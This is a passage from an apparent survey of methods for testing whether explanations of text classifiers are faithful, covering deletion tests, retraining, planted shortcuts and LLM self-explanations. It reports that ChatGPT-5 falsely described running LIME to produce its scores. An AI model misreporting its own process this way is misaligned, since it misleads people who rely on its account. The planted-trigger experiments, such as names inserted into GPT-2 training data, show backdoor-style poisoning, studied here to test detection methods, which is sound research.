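Random search beat LIME on sufficiency for five of the six datasets. Local search beat LIME on sufficiency for all six, and on comprehensiveness for all but the passages and answers. The film-review sentences were short enough for the researchers to try every possible rationale, and local search had found the best one or one within 0.01 points of it.

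The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which produces a single ranking of words, whereas the search methods searched separately for each rationale length and each of the two measures. In a version reported in the paper's supplement, the search methods divided their 1,000 runs among four lengths. They were then significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME was better in 8.

A more basic difficulty is that the search methods optimise the same measure used to evaluate them. A high score then shows that the search worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the measure captures what the classifier relied on. For the clinical trials, local search found words that made the predicted label about 20 points more probable than the full report did, which gives a negative sufficiency value. The selected words left out evidence against that label, like the rationale that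 keeps "chest pain" and drops "denies".

In the supplement, Hase and colleagues defend searching against an objection by De Cao and colleagues. Suppose a network determines whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient set might return a single 8, even though the network counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the search's objective, and that anyone who wants all the digits the network used should define "used" precisely and search for that.

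This is a fair defence of searching, but it means accepting that a sufficient set of words need not be the set the classifier used. The search result is enough to show which few words would preserve a label. Explaining why the classifier chose that label requires another measure, and nobody has yet found a formula for "used by the classifier" that everyone accepts.

Optimising the classifier can also raise sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Hsia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that this can inflate the scores substantially without changing the classifier's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. A good score is therefore weak evidence when it comes from somebody who had a reason to want one.

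Counterfactual training made most of the scores worse. With random search, comprehensiveness on the yes-or-no questions fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points, and sufficiency on the sentence pairs worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues conclude that an ordinary classifier's confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar, and that the higher scores were partly an illusion. That is plausible, but retraining also changed the classifiers. Training on texts with most words missing may have taught them to draw on more words, so that removing a few has less effect.

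### Retraining after every deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered inputs familiar by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR, is short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the features of every training and test example.
2. Remove the highest-ranked 10 per cent, or some larger share, from all of them.
3. Train a new network on the altered training examples and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
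4. Compare the result with networks trained after random removals.

If the method found important features, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random features does. In the image experiments, the basic gradient methods did no better than random selection.

ROAR replaces one problem with another, because the network it tests is not the network that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not drop, the features may have been unimportant, or other features may have carried the same information. For example, if a correct explanation names "awful" and the test removes that word, the new network can learn to use "terrible" instead, which makes the explanation look worthless.

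Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solve the redundancy problem by repeating the explanation step. They mask the top 10 per cent of words, train a new network, apply the explanation method to it, and use the new ranking to mask the next 10 per cent. Once "awful" is gone, the new network depends on "terrible", a faithful method ranks it highly, and the next round removes it. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable features, this recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

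Madsen and colleagues applied this test to eight datasets and two kinds of network, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network with attention. A method scores 0 when it does no better than random, and 100 per cent when the first removal already reduces accuracy to its level with every word masked. Scores varied greatly by task and network. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, scored 56.7 per cent for RoBERTa on sentence pairs but −13.9 per cent for the recurrent network on the same pairs. Attention in the recurrent network scored 75.4 per cent on an artificial reading task and 15.7 per cent on film-review sentences. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible, and that users have to measure faithfulness for their own task and network.

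That advice is hard to follow with retraining, because each round requires a new network and an explanation for every training document. Madsen and colleagues consider the test infeasible for a method as slow as SHAP. The four methods they tested all use gradients or attention weights, so their results are not direct evidence about outside-in methods.

Retraining can also leak the label. The explanations in this test describe the evidence for the correct answer, so the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports that answer, but may leave it in positive ones. A new network can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. This is the same kind of code as the selector's "the" and "a", except that no model was trained to produce it. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly in one reading task after they masked 60 per cent of the words. They argue that leakage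 can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores for images.

### Training the classifier to expect gaps

A solution that takes less computation is to train the classifier to handle missing words before anyone explains it. The EVAL-X judge is a separate network trained this way. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train the classifier itself, much as Hase and colleagues do, so the network being tested is the one people use.

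In each batch, the training procedure leaves half of the documents complete and masks a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa in this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, although training was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. They then gave the networks texts with every word masked, for which a classifier can do no better than guess the most common label. Networks with masked training performed as well as this guess, while those with ordinary training did worse.

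They also checked whether the masks chosen by each explanation method were still unfamiliar to the network, since the training masks are random and an explanation's masks are not. Feng and colleagues had found random shortening useless for their purpose, though they were teaching networks to be uncertain rather than to answer. A statistical test compared the network's internal values on test documents masked by the explanation methods with its values on randomly masked ones. With masked training, the test found almost no sign of unfamiliarity, though it cannot prove that there is no difference.

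Methods that remove words did best in the comparison that followed. It used the scale from the retraining study, on which 100 per cent was meant to be the maximum. On film-review sentences, a simple gradient method scored 40.4 per cent, removing one word at a time scored 171.3 per cent, and searching for the best order of removal scored 187.3 per cent.

Scores above 100 are possible because a ranking can put the words that support the label first and those that oppose it last. Once the supporting words are gone, a mostly negative review may contain only its few words of praise, and the classifier does worse than it would with no words at all. When the researchers ranked words by the size of their effect, ignoring its direction, the method of removing one word at a time scored only 54.9 per cent. So more than two thirds of its original score came from separating the evidence for the label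 from the evidence against it. That separation is useful to know about, but it doesn't show which words mattered most. The score remains ambiguous in this way even when the classifier is accustomed to text with missing words.

Masked training is also unavailable to most people who need an outside-in explanation. Somebody who can only send queries to a company's spam filter cannot retrain it. The company could, but the results would describe the new filter, not the decisions the old one already made. Madsen and colleagues designed the method for masked language models such as RoBERTa, which have already been trained with a placeholder symbol. They left extending it to text-generating models for future work.

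### Comparing scores between classifiers

Even if every shortened text were familiar, a perfect explanation could get a poor score. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two classifiers that add up the contributions of four features. Both output 1.0 for the input, and each explanation lists the contributions exactly. The test removes the features one at a time, largest first, and averages the drops in output.

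| True contributions | Total lost after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second classifier gets a higher score only because it concentrates on one feature. The score also depends on how the classifier combines features. In another example, the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 when either of two features is enough, as with "awful" and "terrible", and 0.925 when the classifier needs both.

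Real networks differ just as much. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose to rescale each score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For the two classifiers in the table, the lowest possible values are 0.50 and 0.35, and both explanations get a normalised score of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and 12 words can be removed in about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. In their experiments with 12 language models, normalisation could change which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations.

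They list eleven studies from leading conferences and journals that compared unnormalised scores between models. One is by Hase and colleagues, who compared ordinary and counterfactual training. Part of the fall from 55.8 to 31.6 points in that study may reflect a lower maximum possible score. The same objection applies to Heyen and colleagues' finding that the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations rose with the size of the language model.

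Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that explanations often got better sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on text from a new domain than on text like the training data. They considered the increase misleading and recommended comparing each score with the score for random words in the same domain. If deleting random words also has a larger effect in the new domain, the increase isn't evidence that the explanation is better there.

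Normalisation does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the highest and lowest possible scores are also measured on shortened texts. If a network's output changes erratically when words are deleted, the search for the highest possible score will find the most erratic changes, and explanations will be judged against them. The rescaled score also hides the size of the effect. When the highest and lowest possible scores are 0.02 apart, an explanation can get a perfect 1 for words that hardly affect the classifier's output.

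### Deletion tests on court judgments

Researchers still use deletion tests to draw conclusions about high-stakes classifiers, despite these problems. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, for example, applied them to LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text. The classifier took the facts of cases before the European Court of Human Rights as input and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants said a state had violated.

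To reduce bias, the researchers added a training penalty that pushed apart the network's representations of words with opposite meanings on warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They trained five pairs of networks, one in each pair with the penalty and one without, and used SHAP to rank the words in 200 test cases. They then kept only the highest-ranked words, replaced the rest with a placeholder, and measured how far the prediction moved in either direction.

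| Share of tokens kept | Sufficiency without penalty | Sufficiency with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Lower scores are better, so the explanations apparently became less faithful in all five pairs. The penalty did not reduce the differences between demographic groups, and predictive performance stayed about the same. Pairing the words at random instead of by opposite meaning had the same effects, so the effects were not specific to stereotypes.

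LegalBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so the test keeps about 5 of them in the first row and about 51 in the last. Without the penalty, keeping ten times as many of the supposedly most important tokens brought the prediction only 0.001 closer to the original. With the penalty, keeping more tokens made the match worse. This may be because the predictions depended mainly on how each network reacts to input made up mostly of placeholders, and the penalty changed this reaction. The researchers acknowledge that such inputs are out of distribution and that the resulting probabilities may be unreliable.

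The SHAP rankings may also have been poor, because the researchers used only 128 altered copies of each case to estimate scores for as many as 512 tokens. Integrated gradients, which doesn't rely on random copies, also showed worse sufficiency with the penalty, so noise in SHAP is unlikely to account for the whole difference. But both results come from the same masking test, and both rely on comparing unnormalised scores between different networks.

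The study advises people who audit legal classifiers to measure fairness directly instead of inferring it from explanation scores. This advice holds whatever caused the change in sufficiency, because the scores moved consistently while the measured disparities between groups did not. The claim that the penalty made the explanations less faithful needs more support, for example from networks trained on masked judgments or from a comparison with randomly chosen tokens.

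## Planting a known reason and checking whether the explanation finds it

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows beforehand which words the classifier relied on. In a planted-shortcut test, researchers choose the word themselves by altering the training data so that an invented token determines the label. They check that the trained classifier has learned this rule, then see whether an explanation ranks the token first. Ribeiro and colleagues also knew which words the classifier used when they measured LIME's recall, but only for classifiers simple enough to read directly. A planted shortcut makes a similar check possible for neural networks.

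### Three rules and how to verify them

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used three datasets: short film-review sentences, full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, and relabelled each copy according to a rule, whatever its words said. The copies made each training set 20 per cent larger. If we call the invented tokens A, B and C, the rules were:

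- **Single token:** A means label 0 and B means label 1.
- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** A before B means label 0, and B before A means label 1.

For the second and third rules, the researchers also put one of the tokens by itself into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so a network that reacted to one token alone would make mistakes in training.

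They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on each combination of dataset and rule. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, every network was at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Networks trained only on the original data scored at chance, 50 per cent, on the same texts, so only the planted tokens could have revealed the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 points or less, which shows that the networks had still learned the original task.

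In about half of the altered texts, the original wording would have supported the rule's label anyway, so the planted token was redundant, like "awful" in a review that also contains "terrible". Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the rule contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

Their main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. They check the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others, so a method that always finds only one token of a pair scores 0.5. They also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find every token in the shortcut.

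### The best method depends on the network

A word's gradient has hundreds of numbers, one for each dimension of the word's numerical representation, and a method has to reduce them to one score. In the table, "gradient length" is the length of the vector these numbers form, while "gradient × input" multiplies each number by the matching one in the representation and adds up the results. The figures are precision averaged over the three datasets, using one of the better settings for integrated gradients and LIME.

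| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information bypass layers, but they did not test this.

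LIME was less accurate than gradient length on BERT's two-token rules but more accurate than the other two gradient methods. It was also the most consistent of the four, with a lowest precision of 0.59 across all 18 combinations of network, dataset and rule, compared with lows of 0.29 to 0.47 for the others. This is encouraging for someone who can only query a classifier, because LIME was the only method tested that didn't need the network's internals.

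Small changes to how a method was run had a large effect on its results. When the researchers averaged the numbers in BERT's gradients instead of taking their length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancelled out. LIME found the single token in toxic comments 67 per cent of the time with 100 altered copies and 98 per cent with 1,000. The LIME figures in the table come from replacing removed words with the token that BERT uses for unknown words. Deleting the words instead, as standard LIME does, lowered precision on the ordered pairs in toxic comments from 0.78 to 0.58, but worked slightly better on full IMDB reviews.

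A method can also have high precision and still rank one of the planted tokens very low. For the token-in-context rule in IMDB reviews, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. It usually put at least one of the two tokens near the top, but in some reviews the other was at least about a hundred places lower. In those reviews, a developer reading the top ten words would have seen only half of the rule. All these results come from one trained network per setting, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

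### Shortcuts that decide only some of the labels

Real shortcuts are rarely as reliable as an invented token. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive extracts from IMDB reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the extracts. When only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the name linked to the opposite sentiment into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. At 1 per cent, the model misclassified every test review altered this way. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names were rarer and a fifth of the training reviews containing one had the opposite label.

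The researchers then took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the name linked to negative reviews or a random name. They measured how well each explanation method's scores separated the linked name from the random ones. LIME did about as well as a new method that reads the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Both did better than integrated gradients. The attention-based method left a wider gap between the scores of the linked and random names, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needed only one pass through the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

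The random names are a useful control. A method that favoured strange tokens could pass the test by Bastings and colleagues without detecting reliance on the shortcut, because they report rankings only for networks that had learned it. They could check for this by explaining the networks trained on the original data, for which the same tokens should not rank first.

However, the correct explanation for an individual review is less certain here. GPT-2 still labelled 54 per cent of the positive reviews correctly when they contained the misleading name, and the name may have had little influence on some of these. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a study of classifiers that combine images and text, addresses this problem by keeping only the shortcut cases in which the prediction verifiably follows the shortcut. Its explanation method flagged every case with a planted image marker and 73.8 per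 cent of those with a planted line of text, and it raised no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. The samples were small, starting from 10 or 15 inputs per group.

### Training data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed the design by removing every clue to the label. They made sequences of 20 tokens in random order and gave them random labels. One dataset used only "table", "the" and full stops, another used only commas and full stops, and a third used various punctuation marks, each once per sequence. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times on each dataset with different random seeds. As expected, the networks did no better than chance.

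Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each explanation method ranked first in each test sequence. Over many sequences, a method without preferences should choose all positions equally often, and all tokens equally often. They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They calculated three kinds of bias, separately for positions and for tokens:

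- **Aggregate bias** is the distance between a method's choices, pooled over the ten networks, and an even spread.
- **Consistency bias** is the average distance between a method's choices for two networks trained with different seeds.
- **Attribution bias** is a method's average distance from the other methods.

This table shows the aggregate bias averaged over the three datasets. Lower is better. Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that scores neighbouring words in groups.

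| Method | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token: BERT | Token: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The plain gradient was the most biased method overall. For commas and full stops on ModernBERT, its position bias was 0.66, because it strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while LIME's was 0.07. ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but more token bias.

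These numbers do not show that the explanations were wrong. With random labels, the data contain no reason to prefer the first position, but a network can still respond to it because of its earlier training or random starting values. An explanation that names the first token would then be faithful. The consistency results suggest that the networks contribute to the position preferences, because the same method's preferences differed between seeds by an average of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, more than chance would produce. But the methods also disagreed about the same networks, so the networks cannot be the only source.

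In all six combinations of network and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose also had the highest aggregate position bias. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation that differs from the rest is more likely to be unreliable. The planted shortcuts are a reason for caution, since on BERT's two-token rules the most accurate method was far ahead of the other three, and a majority vote could have overruled it.

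Kamp and colleagues also calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the punctuation data. Both were close to zero for every method, and they concluded that these measures could not detect the gradient's bias. But this result was almost inevitable because they used the probability of the assigned label, which was random. A deletion that raised this probability in one sequence would tend to lower it in another, so the average would be near zero even if each deletion had a large effect. Using the label the network predicted would avoid this problem.

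In a second experiment, the networks learned to recognise statements about causes, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. Each text joined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers used every possible order. If one sentence contains the strongest evidence, the top-ranked word should move with that sentence. The explanations for BERT tended to favour words in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT's causal texts, Partition SHAP had an aggregate bias of 0.11 and LIME only 0.01.

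### Joining sentences of different classes

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, constructed a known answer without retraining the classifier. They joined sentences with different labels into a "mosaic", for example two positive and two negative film-review sentences in random order. They used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. If someone asks for the evidence that the mosaic is negative, words in the negative sentences should get positive scores and words in the positive sentences should get negative scores. The measure is

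TextFocus = size of the scores with the expected sign / size of all scores

after dividing each sentence's scores by its length. Scores with random signs give about 0.5.

The researchers tested six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used four-sentence mosaics for short film reviews and for tweets labelled with one of six emotions, and joined two texts at a time for the longer IMDB reviews.

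| Method | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient × activation, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated gradients came first overall and LIME second, though LIME was ahead on IMDB. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a blank input, and Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. The plain gradient did poorly here, although it succeeded at finding planted tokens in BERT. The two results are compatible because Mariotti and colleagues averaged the numbers in each gradient, and that version also failed the planted-shortcut test.

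As a check, integrated gradients was applied to an untrained network with random parameters. The average TextFocus score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so TextFocus responds to what a network has learned. Repeating the same sentence within a mosaic produced similar word rankings in each position.

A sentence's label is still only a rough guide to what the classifier used. In the negative sentence "The cast is charming, but the film is a bore," an explanation that counts "charming" as evidence against a negative label is probably faithful, yet TextFocus treats it as an error. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call shared evidence. They also acknowledge missing evidence, where a sentence contains nothing that supports its label. Selecting correctly classified sentences helps with missing evidence, but it only shows that the classifier found support in each sentence on its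 own. In a mosaic, the classifier might rely mostly on another sentence.

TextFocus also doesn't measure whether a method found the right words within a sentence. A method would get a perfect 1 if it gave all its positive scores to "the" in negative sentences and all its negative scores to "the" in positive ones. A high score therefore shows that the method can identify which sentences contain the evidence and which class that evidence supports.

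### True of the data or true of the classifier

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for a label in the data from those that influence a model's prediction. Only the features that influence the prediction can serve as ground truth for faithfulness.

The distinction matters for GECOBench, a benchmark that Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built from 1,610 sentences, each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. The classifier has to identify the version, and the altered words, such as "she" and "her", count as the correct explanation. LIME, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP did best on BERT, although Gradient SHAP had performed at chance in TextFocus. But none matched a baseline that measures how strongly each word is associated with each label in the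 data. That baseline does not use the classifier and gives a word the same score in every sentence, so it cannot faithfully explain a particular decision.

Wilming and colleagues say they are measuring whether explanations are correct about the data. They also found that explanations agreed better with the altered words after they retrained the part of BERT that represents individual words. They attribute the earlier disagreement partly to gender stereotypes BERT learned in its original training. If a network treats "kitchen" as evidence that a sentence is female, an explanation should select that word, but doing so would lower its GECOBench score. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation method failed or that it correctly revealed the network's use of a stereotype.

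In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show how often networks trained on the same data use different patterns. In a dataset of sentence pairs, "never" is strongly associated with the label "contradiction", but a classifier may not rely on it. Their procedure finds such patterns, then has a language model edit each one out of a text while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, they conclude that the classifier was using the pattern. Of ten candidate patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The procedure found no pattern that classifiers of film-review sentiment used.

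*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) tests LIME on a random forest. Three numerical features determine the labels, and seven others are noisy mixtures of them. The study scores LIME's explanations separately against the three original features and against the forest's own ranking of features. Separate scores make sense because the forest could get much of the same information from the mixtures.

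Even a standard based on the classifier requires choosing how to define true importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one component at a time from artificial images, tables and time series, and define its true importance as the change in the classifier's score. They designed the data so that the altered inputs would still be normal inputs for the classifier. But in the invented review with "awful" and "terrible", each word's true importance would be 0.03 under this definition, and the equally correct Shapley value of 0.29 would count as an error.

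### What a pass or a failure shows

A planted token is easy to find because it has a large effect on the score, few other words have as large an effect, and the researchers know how many tokens to look for. When a classifier adds up weak evidence from 200 words, no single word drives the decision, and small errors in the words' scores can determine which one ranks first. LIME's near-perfect precision on single tokens therefore doesn't show much about how well it would rank those 200 words.

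On the LSTM, gradient × input found the token every time in all three datasets when the rule depended on a single token, but its precision on IMDB reviews fell to 0.35 when the rule also required a context token. Bastings and colleagues tested only rules about specific words, which are easier to show in a list of words than a dependence on review length.

Failure is more informative than success, provided that the researchers have verified that the classifier uses the planted rule. If a method cannot find the one token that determines a label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence from the same network. The failure counts against the version and settings tested, not against every method with the same name.

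A method that has passed can also provide some evidence that a shortcut is absent. If LIME reliably finds single-token shortcuts in a certain kind of network, and no suspicious word ranks highly across many decisions of one such network, such a shortcut is less likely. But someone who can only query a classifier would have to plant the token in a classifier of their own, and the differences between BERT and the LSTM suggest that the result might not carry over to the one they are querying.

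## Asking a language model which words decided its answer

Many people now classify text by prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier. They give the model a review, ask whether it is positive or negative, and then ask which words mattered. Researchers call the resulting list of words a self-explanation, because the same model also produced the label.

A model's list of the words that decided its answer is outside evidence, though it can look like a view from inside. The model produces the list as it produces any other text, and no step in the procedure examines the computation behind the label. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the model might be able to reproduce its earlier decision, because it uses the same parameters both times. They add that a model that imitates people well, both in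 labelling reviews and in picking out important words, could give lists that fit its labels without any information about its own workings.

A model's explanation of how it chose the important words is itself generated text, not a record of the process. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models decide whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as the same camera, and score the parts of each record by importance. They then asked the models for the exact procedure behind the scores. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME and included the formula for weighting altered copies of the input. This description was false, because LIME needs many queries and the scores came from a single response. Several other replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama 3.1 8B named a different method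 from one record to the next. Claude 4.6 Sonnet described a rule of thumb and denied running LIME. Teofili and colleagues consider Claude's account the most transparent, but they analysed the replies only qualitatively, and a consistent account can still be wrong.

### Removing the listed words and asking again

Madsen and colleagues designed an early systematic test that needs only text replies, so it works on services that don't reveal probabilities. For sentiment, it goes as follows:

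1. The model labels a review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. The prompt warns that some words may be missing.
2. In a separate session, the model lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces those words in the review with a redaction marker.
4. In a new session, the model labels the redacted review. The list passes if the model can no longer determine the sentiment.

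The test uses a new session because a model might change its answer within a conversation just because someone had asked for a change. The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation this way. In a redaction, the model blanks out the important words itself. In a counterfactual edit, it changes the text as little as possible to reverse the sentiment, and the edit passes if the model then gives the opposite label.

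They tested Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The models classified 25,000 IMDB film reviews, answered questions about short stories from two datasets (bAbI and MCTest), and judged whether one passage follows from the other in 277 pairs.

No kind of explanation did best for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactual edits were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactual edits worked only on film reviews, and its word lists worked only on the passage pairs and on bAbI, whose questions depend on two words, a person and a place. Larger models usually did better, but Mistral 7B produced by far the best word lists for film reviews, and Falcon 40B was worse than Falcon 7B at redacting bAbI stories.

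Llama 2 70B had similar pass rates whether the prompt asked how "you" or how "a human" would classify the text. This is consistent with the model drawing on general knowledge about sentiment words in both cases, but similar pass rates don't prove that it listed the same words. The researchers discarded every text the model had mislabelled, so the results don't cover explanations of mistakes.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied a stricter version of the check to Tulu 2 models, which are built on Llama 2. They counted only explanations that named, redacted or changed exactly one word, so an explanation could not pass the check by removing most of the text. The table shows how often the label changed before and after they trained the models to give better explanations.

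| Model and explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, named word | 12% → 30% | 20% → 46% | 25% → 20% |
| 7B, redaction | 10% → 27% | 24% → 36% | 24% → 32% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17% → 24% | 8% → 17% | 9% → 25% |
| 13B, named word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| 13B, redaction | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| 13B, counterfactual | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

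A score of 100 per cent was never achievable, so the untrained scores are less poor than they look. For 1,000 tweets, Doi and colleagues redacted each word in turn and found the one whose loss most reduced the probability of the model's label. Removing that word changed the label for only 34 per cent of tweets with the 7B model and 30 per cent with the 13B model. The words the models named changed it for 12 and 13 per cent of the same number of tweets, between a third and a half as often as the words found by direct search.

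### What a failed check shows

A failed check refutes the narrow claim that the model cannot determine the sentiment without the listed words. It doesn't show that those words had no influence on the original decision.

One reason is redundancy, as with "awful" and "terrible", and another is inference from context. Suppose a review reads "An awful film. I asked for my money back." With "awful" redacted, a capable model can still infer from the refund request that the reviewer was unhappy. It may have relied on "awful" in the full review and used the refund request only when that word was missing. The gaps may also help the model infer the label, just as a selector's choice of words can encode it.

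This makes it hard to compare models of different abilities. A model that is better at inferring what a text implies can keep the same label after more words are removed, so it may fail more checks than a weaker model with equally good lists.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a failed test is less informative than a passed one, since another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. They still treat one failing prompt as a serious problem, because ordinary users phrase requests in many ways and seldom question the answers. That is a good reason for users to be cautious, but it doesn't show what a model could do with a different prompt.

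A pass can also be uninformative. A model that redacted the whole text would pass, and the researchers set no limit on length, though they saw no such case. In one example, they asked for as few edits as possible to a three-sentence complaint about a film on Ned Kelly. Llama 2 70B rewrote the entire review as praise, calling the film "a must-see". It then labelled the new review positive, so the edit counted as faithful even though it doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

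A fairer check would, for comparison, also remove the same number of random words and the most influential words a search can find. If the service returns probabilities, the check would also record how much the score changed.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

Among small and medium-sized models, larger ones are better at editing a text so that their own label changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often a model's edit changed its own label.

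In one condition, the model was told to name the key words behind its label and then edit them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the instruction made explanations look better without making them more faithful. The smaller edits alone could explain why the label changed less often, since changing fewer words is less likely to reverse it.

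*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports the same trade-off, with models readily producing edits that change the label, but not edits that are also minimal. The models did not try to predict their own response to an edit without being told to, and telling them to did not significantly improve the results. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual edits.

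Teofili and colleagues' comparison of record pairs comes closer to testing word lists in recent models. ChatGPT-5 gave the most faithful importance scores, Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave the counterfactual edits that most often changed the answer, and Llama 3.1 8B was generally a little worse at both. Each model's importance rankings depended on the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between prompts averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. This doesn't prove the rankings were unfaithful, because each prompt also asked for the answer itself, and the model may have reached that answer differently each time.

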